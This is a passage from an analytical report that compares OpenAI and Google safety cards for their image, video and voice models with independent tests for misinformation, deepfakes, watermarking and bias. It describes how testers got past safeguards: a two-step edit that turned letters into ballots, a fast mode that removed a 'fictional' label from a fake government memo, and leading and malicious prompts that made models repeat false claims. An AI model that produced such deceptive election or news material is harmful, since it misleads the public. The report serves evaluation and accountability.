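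The next version, GPT-Live-1.1, has its own system card. The model opened to developers on 19 November, according to 自由時報電子報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. OpenAI's index lists the card below an update dated 29 October. If the list runs from newest to oldest, OpenAI published the card about three weeks or more before the developer release. Whether the card covers connections to outside models still needs to be checked.

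OpenAI also has an older line of voice models for developers, called GPT-Realtime. The index's latest updates have no entry for GPT-Realtime-2, which came out in May 2026, or for GPT-Realtime-1.5, which Google used as a comparison for Flash Live. Those updates seem to go back only to October, so OpenAI may have published something earlier.

### Severe risks

OpenAI has applied its Preparedness Framework differently in each of the four documents.

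| Document | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Own assessment | Low for cybersecurity and biological threats, medium for persuasion |
| GPT-4o image addendum, March 2025 | Relied on the earlier GPT-4o assessment | No new evaluations |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | New tests for biological risk and cybersecurity, and an argument without tests for AI self-improvement | Below the High threshold in both tested categories |
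| GPT-Live, July 2026 | New review by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, with some reliance on other models | Not plausibly High in any category without delegation |

The 2025 addendum addresses the Preparedness Framework only in a footnote, where OpenAI states that the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations" beyond those for GPT-4o. Google also relies on another model's evaluations for its Gemini variants, but it gives more explanation. The lack of additional evaluations also seems at odds with OpenAI's warning in the same document about diagrams for making weapons.

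For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested the image models directly, using questions from its biological and cyber tests for language models. It told the image models to draw a picture containing their reasoning and a final answer, then graded the answer in the picture. No Google card in this comparison reports a severe-risk test in which a model answered through images. For Nano Banana 2, Google relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produces only text.

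The method tests whether an image model can write a correct, legible answer, but not whether a diagram would help someone more than a written answer, which is the distinctive risk of an image model. To test that, OpenAI could ask experts to compare diagrams with text instructions for the same steps, or measure how well novices follow each in a harmless task.

As a precaution, OpenAI still treats the Images 2.5 models as if they had High capability in biology. A monitoring model checks every input and output against a biological safety policy written for images. OpenAI reports that this monitor is about as accurate as the one for text, but gives no figures for either. OpenAI ran no test for AI self-improvement because image models can't write and run code, and one could make the same argument for Veo.

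OpenAI's reasoning for GPT-Live is close to Google's for Flash Live. OpenAI didn't test the models for AI self-improvement because they were "less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking", a text model, on several intelligence tests. On cybersecurity, it argues that the voice models can't run code and have little access to tools of their own. Both arguments are reasonable, but the card gives no scores for GPT-Live in any of the three categories, and a reader can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group saw any.

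Google's evidence is easier to follow because readers can trace its claim about Flash Live to published test results, though those results are for text models. The GPT-Live card doesn't link its conclusion to any comparable results.

The companies' approaches to persuasion have also diverged. OpenAI no longer rates it, because it isn't among the three categories in the company's current framework. Red teamers tested GPT-Live for scams and manipulation, but the result doesn't count towards a severe-risk threshold. Google has a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation but hasn't published a test of a voice model against it. Neither company's 2026 card therefore shows how persuasive its voice model is.

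### Comparison by criterion

The table covers the documents discussed above. A company that reports less may have done similar work without publishing it.

| Criterion | Where Google reports more | Where OpenAI reports more |
|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Harmful manipulation as a severe risk | Voice imitation, speaker identification, emotional reliance, living artists' styles and public figures |
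| Test design | Separation between development and assurance evaluations | Sources of the test prompts, and results with and without one layer of safeguards (2025) |
| Rates of unsafe output | None for the media and voice models compared | Overall and by category for images, and safety scores by category for GPT-Live |
| Needless refusals | None for the media and voice models compared | Rates for GPT-4o images, but none for Images 2.5 |
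| Bias | Skew towards light skin in Veo 3, without a figure | Gender, race and skin tone for GPT-4o images, but nothing for Images 2.5 |
| Outside testers | External groups designed their own tests of Veo 2 | External red teamers for GPT-4o images and GPT-Live |
| Safeguards | Filtering steps for Imagen 4's training data | How each layer works, and the accuracy of the classifier for children |
| Severe risks | Detailed tests and scores for the text models that the cards rely on | Direct tests of Images 2.5 through pictures, without scores |
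| Quality and limitations | Benchmark or Elo scores, and lists of specific weaknesses | Little in these safety documents |
| Architecture and training | Network design, data and hardware, sometimes in another card | Short, general descriptions |
| Publication date | Same day for Imagen 4 and Nano Banana 2, three days late for Veo 3 | Same day for Images 2.5 |

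## Comparing the cards with independent tests of the released models

Google rarely reports in its cards for media and voice models how often those models produce harmful material. Journalists, a policy institute and a company that tracks misinformation have supplied some of this information through their own tests. They use the models as the public does, after release and with the filters on, and choose their own prompts. They found that Google's image generators readily produce illustrations for false news stories. This often does not contradict the cards, because Google's six policy categories mostly don't cover false news.

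### Nano Banana and false news

The clearest result is for Nano Banana Pro and comes from NewsGuard, which rates news sites and sells AI safety services. In *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) took 30 false claims that had recently spread online, five each on health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, global brands and Russian influence operations. They turned each claim into a short prompt and gave it to the model through Gemini. All 30 prompts produced a convincing image on the first attempt.

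For three of the claims, the model added realistic details that NewsGuard hadn't asked for. For example, a fake social media post attributed to the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel included her real name, which wasn't in the prompt. NewsGuard thinks the model searched for it. A safety test of the model without search could miss this problem.

Google asked to see the images but didn't comment on the samples NewsGuard sent.

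The Nano Banana Pro card has no safety figures for NewsGuard's result to contradict. Of the card's six policy categories, the closest to NewsGuard's subject is medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, which covers at most the health claims. A fake CNN report that vaccines cause autism arguably belongs there, but a fake broadcast about tariffs doesn't fit any of the six. Google could have tested the model thoroughly against its own categories, found few violations, and still released a model that failed on every NewsGuard prompt. Google's general use policy forbids misleading people, but it is a rule for users.

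Nine of the prompts involved public figures, and the model depicted them every time. NewsGuard found no stated policy against this, but The Verge reported in *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* that Google's rules prohibit content involving real figures such as the president. In The Verge's trial, the free version made pictures of a plane flying into the twin towers and of a gunman hiding in the bushes at Dealey Plaza, where John F. Kennedy was shot. The first picture is weak evidence of a failure, since a history teacher might want the same one. PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) also reported few safeguards against recreating someone's likeness.

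The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested image generators before the 2026 midterm elections. In the spring, all six generators produced fake election material, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The center repeated the tests in October, and Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reported real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Gemini's images had become more realistic and had lost their visible watermark.

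In one of the center's examples, researchers asked Runway, another company's image generator, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, and it produced one with ordinary letters instead. They then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the letters with ballots, which it did. The Nano Banana 2 card gives no safety results for this kind of edit to an uploaded picture.

### Veo 3, fake events and hateful videos

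Reporters began testing Veo 3 soon after its launch in May 2025. The title of TIME's *Google's Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025) states its main finding. A reviewer at The Verge needed no clever workaround to make a video of Seattle's Space Needle on fire and, from a personal photo, one of Mount Rainier erupting (*Google's Veo 3 AI video generator is a slop monger's dream*).

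Al Jazeera's *Google’s AI video tool amplifies fears of an increase in misinformation* described two other fakes that reached the public. The National Guard had to debunk a TikTok video of a supposed soldier preparing to gas protesters in Los Angeles. To test the model, Alejandra Caraballo of Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic made a false news report that an orca had sunk J.K. Rowling's yacht.

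These examples are consistent with the Veo 3 card's sentence about "areas of content policy violations and potential abuse". They can't confirm it, because the card doesn't name the areas and a video of a burning tower probably doesn't break Google's content rules.

Hateful videos do break those rules. In July 2025, Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop* described racist and antisemitic TikTok videos that people had "seemingly" made with Veo 3. The most popular, with 14.2 million views, shows a white police officer spotting a Black person and opening fire. Others had about 25,000 to 5.3 million views.

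If Media Matters correctly attributed the videos to Veo 3, some hateful material still got past Google's safeguards after the company had mitigated "specific issues" before launch. Media Matters based the attribution on the length of the clips and on signs such as a Veo label in the corner, hashtags and visible errors. Hashtags are weaker evidence, since anyone can add one. The videos also can't show how often Veo 3 fails, because nobody knows how many requests it refused.

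It is also unclear how much of the racism came from the model. One video shows monkeys overrunning a restaurant, under the words "Average Waffle House in Atlanta". If the creator added the words afterwards, Google's filters may have checked only a strange animal video. That wouldn't explain videos in which the characters say something racist, unless someone replaced the sound.

### Voice models

NewsGuard also ran the main outside test of Google's voice products. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested Gemini Live, ChatGPT Voice and Amazon's Alexa+ in February 2026. They asked each product about 20 false claims in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious request for a script that presented it as fact. Gemini Live repeated a false claim in 14 of 60 cases, ChatGPT Voice in 13 and Alexa+ in none.

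In the article's opening, Gemini Live fails on 50% of malicious requests and ChatGPT Voice on 45%, but the main text has the figures the other way round. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* agrees with the main text and puts both products at 5% for neutral questions. On these figures, Gemini Live's 14 failures would be nine on malicious requests, one on neutral questions and four on leading ones.

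Gemini Live did worst on claims from foreign disinformation campaigns, repeating them in 6 of 15 cases, compared with 1 of 15 for health claims. A policy that covers medical advice but not political falsehoods could produce this pattern, though the samples are too small to establish that it did. Google didn't reply to two requests for comment.

NewsGuard's test can't confirm or contradict the Gemini 3.1 Flash Live card. NewsGuard published its results five weeks before the card's date, so it must have tested an earlier model, presumably a version of Gemini 2.5 native audio, which has no card of its own. The test also measured only what the products said, so it provides no evidence about voice imitation or speaker identification.

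### Comparison with rival products

NewsGuard has used similar methods to test several companies' products. In October 2025, OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced videos advancing 16 of 20 false claims (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). The table compares that result with the tests of Google's products. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, which assumes that the claims were a random sample.

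| Product | Output | False claims advanced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | Images | 30 of 30 | 88–100% |
| Sora 2 | Video | 16 of 20 | 56–94% |
| Gemini Live, malicious requests | Speech | 9 of 20 | 23–68% |
| ChatGPT Voice, malicious requests | Speech | 10 of 20 | 27–73% |
| Alexa+, malicious requests | Speech | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |

The results for Gemini Live and ChatGPT Voice are too close to rank. If Nano Banana Pro and Sora 2 were equally permissive, a gap as large as theirs would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But NewsGuard tested the two with different claims, and chose claims for Nano Banana Pro that would work as images, so the gap doesn't prove that Google's safeguards were weaker.

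Alexa+ declined every request in the audit, which shows that a voice product can do so. But the audit included no harmless requests for radio scripts, so it doesn't show whether Alexa+ also refuses requests it should allow.

Results can also depend heavily on the subject. In the same month that the Brennan Center reported OpenAI's improvement, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator had produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time. OpenAI reported about 1% unsafe images on difficult prompts for its September models. These results can all be accurate. NewsGuard may count a fake picture of a candidate as a failure even if OpenAI's policies allow it, and a generator that turns ballot fraud into a cartoon may treat an attack on a politician differently.

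### Gemini Omni

The evidence on Gemini Omni comes mostly from a reviewer's trial. Johnson (2026), in *Google's new anything-to-anything AI model is wild*, described making a deepfake that showed her in front of the Eiffel Tower. According to AI Directory, she used Omni Flash in Flow, Google's video app, and some clips still had obvious glitches, such as objects changing shape.

The trial doesn't contradict the May 2026 card, in which Google says it restricts changes to speech in existing videos. Google repeated this in its launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini Omni*, and said it was still testing speech editing. Making a new video of a person is a different feature, and eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* reports that users must record themselves saying a series of numbers before Omni can create an avatar of them.

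That step should make it harder to create an avatar of someone else. Johnson's deepfake didn't test this, because she was the person in the video and had agreed to appear. A more useful test would have one volunteer try to make a video of another who has consented but doesn't help.

### How easily people can spot Veo's fakes

Google claims that Veo 3's deepfakes are worse than those from dedicated tools and that small errors generally give them away. None of the tests above compared Veo 3 with a dedicated deepfake tool, so they don't show which is better. The Verge's reviewer found that Veo 3 refused to use the reviewer's own photos to make a video with specific dialogue. This is evidence that a safeguard worked, at least for those photos, but not evidence of how good Veo 3's deepfakes are.

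The evidence on small errors is mixed. In *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests*, a fact-check of supposed protest videos, Tariq (2025) pointed to blank signs and garbled text. This supports Google's view that errors reveal the fakes, but viewers have to look for the errors. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project, examined an eight-second Veo clip in which a TV reporter in Mexico City watches a motorcyclist fall into a flooded pothole. The clip received thousands of likes and shares. Many commenters asked whether it was real, so they were suspicious but evidently couldn't tell.

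In both cases, the fact-checkers also relied on Google's visible mark, which suggests that the errors alone weren't always enough. Neither video is a deepfake in the strict sense, because both show invented events rather than a particular real person. Google's claims about deepfakes therefore don't cover the kind of fake that fact-checkers kept finding.

Soon after Veo 3's launch, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) described the model's output as extremely faithful to reality, though this was an opinion and not a test result.

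### Whether SynthID works and who can check it

Google says in the Veo 3 card that SynthID can partly mitigate the risk of deepfakes, but it can do so only if the watermark survives editing and people can check for it.

There is little evidence on whether the watermark survives editing and sharing. Novak (2026) states in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that it survives cropping and general photo editing, but doesn't report a test. EconoTimes reports that the invisible watermark was still present in Gemini's election images in October 2026. That confirms Google was adding it, but not that it would survive once people had edited and shared the images.

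When Google published the Veo 3 card in May 2025, most viewers couldn't use SynthID, the safeguard it described. According to Novak, Google gave consumers no way to check for SynthID until the end of 2025, when it added a checker to Gemini. By May 2026, people could also check Omni's videos in Chrome and Google Search. On 7 October 2026, Google opened SynthID.com, where anyone with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account can upload an image or video to check for SynthID.

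The website recognises media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Novak uploaded a picture made with Grok and got the result that it was "unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner", along with a warning that another company's tool might have made it. The result was correct, but people in a hurry could easily take it to mean that the picture was real.

That mistake could be serious. Suppose people check 100 suspicious images, half of them real and half AI-generated, and 30 of the AI images come from companies that use SynthID. If the detector finds 95% of the watermarks and raises no false alarms, it will flag 28 or 29 images. Of the 71 or 72 images it doesn't flag, 21 or 22 (about 30%) will be AI-generated.

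Chatbots can also add their own errors. When Novak asked about a picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and a McDonald's mascot, Gemini correctly identified it as artificial. Its answer also described the picture as based on a real photograph from March 2024, but Novak found no sign that such a photograph exists. The result of a watermark check is more reliable than the chatbot's explanation of it.

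NewsGuard showed Sora videos to three chatbots. Gemini identified all the videos with OpenAI's visible watermark, but it failed 78% of the time on copies without it, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. ChatGPT and Grok did worse. The test probably measured how well chatbots judge a video from its appearance, so it is weak evidence about SynthID.

*Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that California now requires AI-generated images to carry digital labels, but that most chatbots don't look for them. People can see a visible mark without a tool. NewsGuard found that the one on Nano Banana Pro's images was easy to remove, but it still helped people recognize fakes that were shared unaltered. Gemini's images no longer carry the visible mark, so the public depends more on SynthID.

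### Skin tone

None of the prompt tests above measured the skew towards lighter skin that Google found in Veo 3. The TikTok videos that Media Matters found aren't useful evidence of it either, because their creators were seeking racist stereotypes rather than leaving skin tone to the model.

The Markup's *How We Tested AI Generated Dance Videos* (2026) describes a test of how Veo 3.1 and three rivals depict dance. Working with the news organisation CalMatters, The Markup used nine prompts, for dances ranging from the Macarena to Mexican folklórico. Nine prompts are too few to measure a skew in skin tone. A request for a traditional dance also suggests who should appear in the video, so it doesn't leave race open the way a request for "a doctor" does.

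Outsiders could check Google's finding without its help by choosing 140 professions, the number Google used, and making one video of each. That would be enough to detect a large skew, and at eight seconds each, the clips would last less than 20 minutes in total. Several people should judge skin tone independently, because lighting affects how it looks on video.

### Matching a test to a card

An outside test is most useful when it covers the same model as the card. NewsGuard's test of Nano Banana Pro matches well because the results came out 13 days after the model's release. The Brennan Center's October test is harder to match because Ahmed refers to "Gemini" without naming the image model. The card for Nano Banana 2.1 is dated 6 October, so the center may have tested that model or an older one.

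Even a test of the right model may not apply to every version of the product. In its first round of tests, the Brennan Center found that ChatGPT's slower mode refused to remove a "fictional" label from a fake government memo, while the fast mode removed it on request. OpenAI later fixed this. Testers should therefore record the date, app, subscription and mode as well as the model's name. Publishing the prompts would also help, but NewsGuard draws its claims from a private database, so others can't fully repeat its tests.

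All of these test a product with its filters on, so a failure shows that the model and its safeguards failed together, but not which of them to fix. A refusal is just as hard to interpret. When Veo 3 refused to make The Verge's reviewer speak, the model may have been unable to do it well or a filter may have blocked it, and outsiders who only have the app can't tell which.
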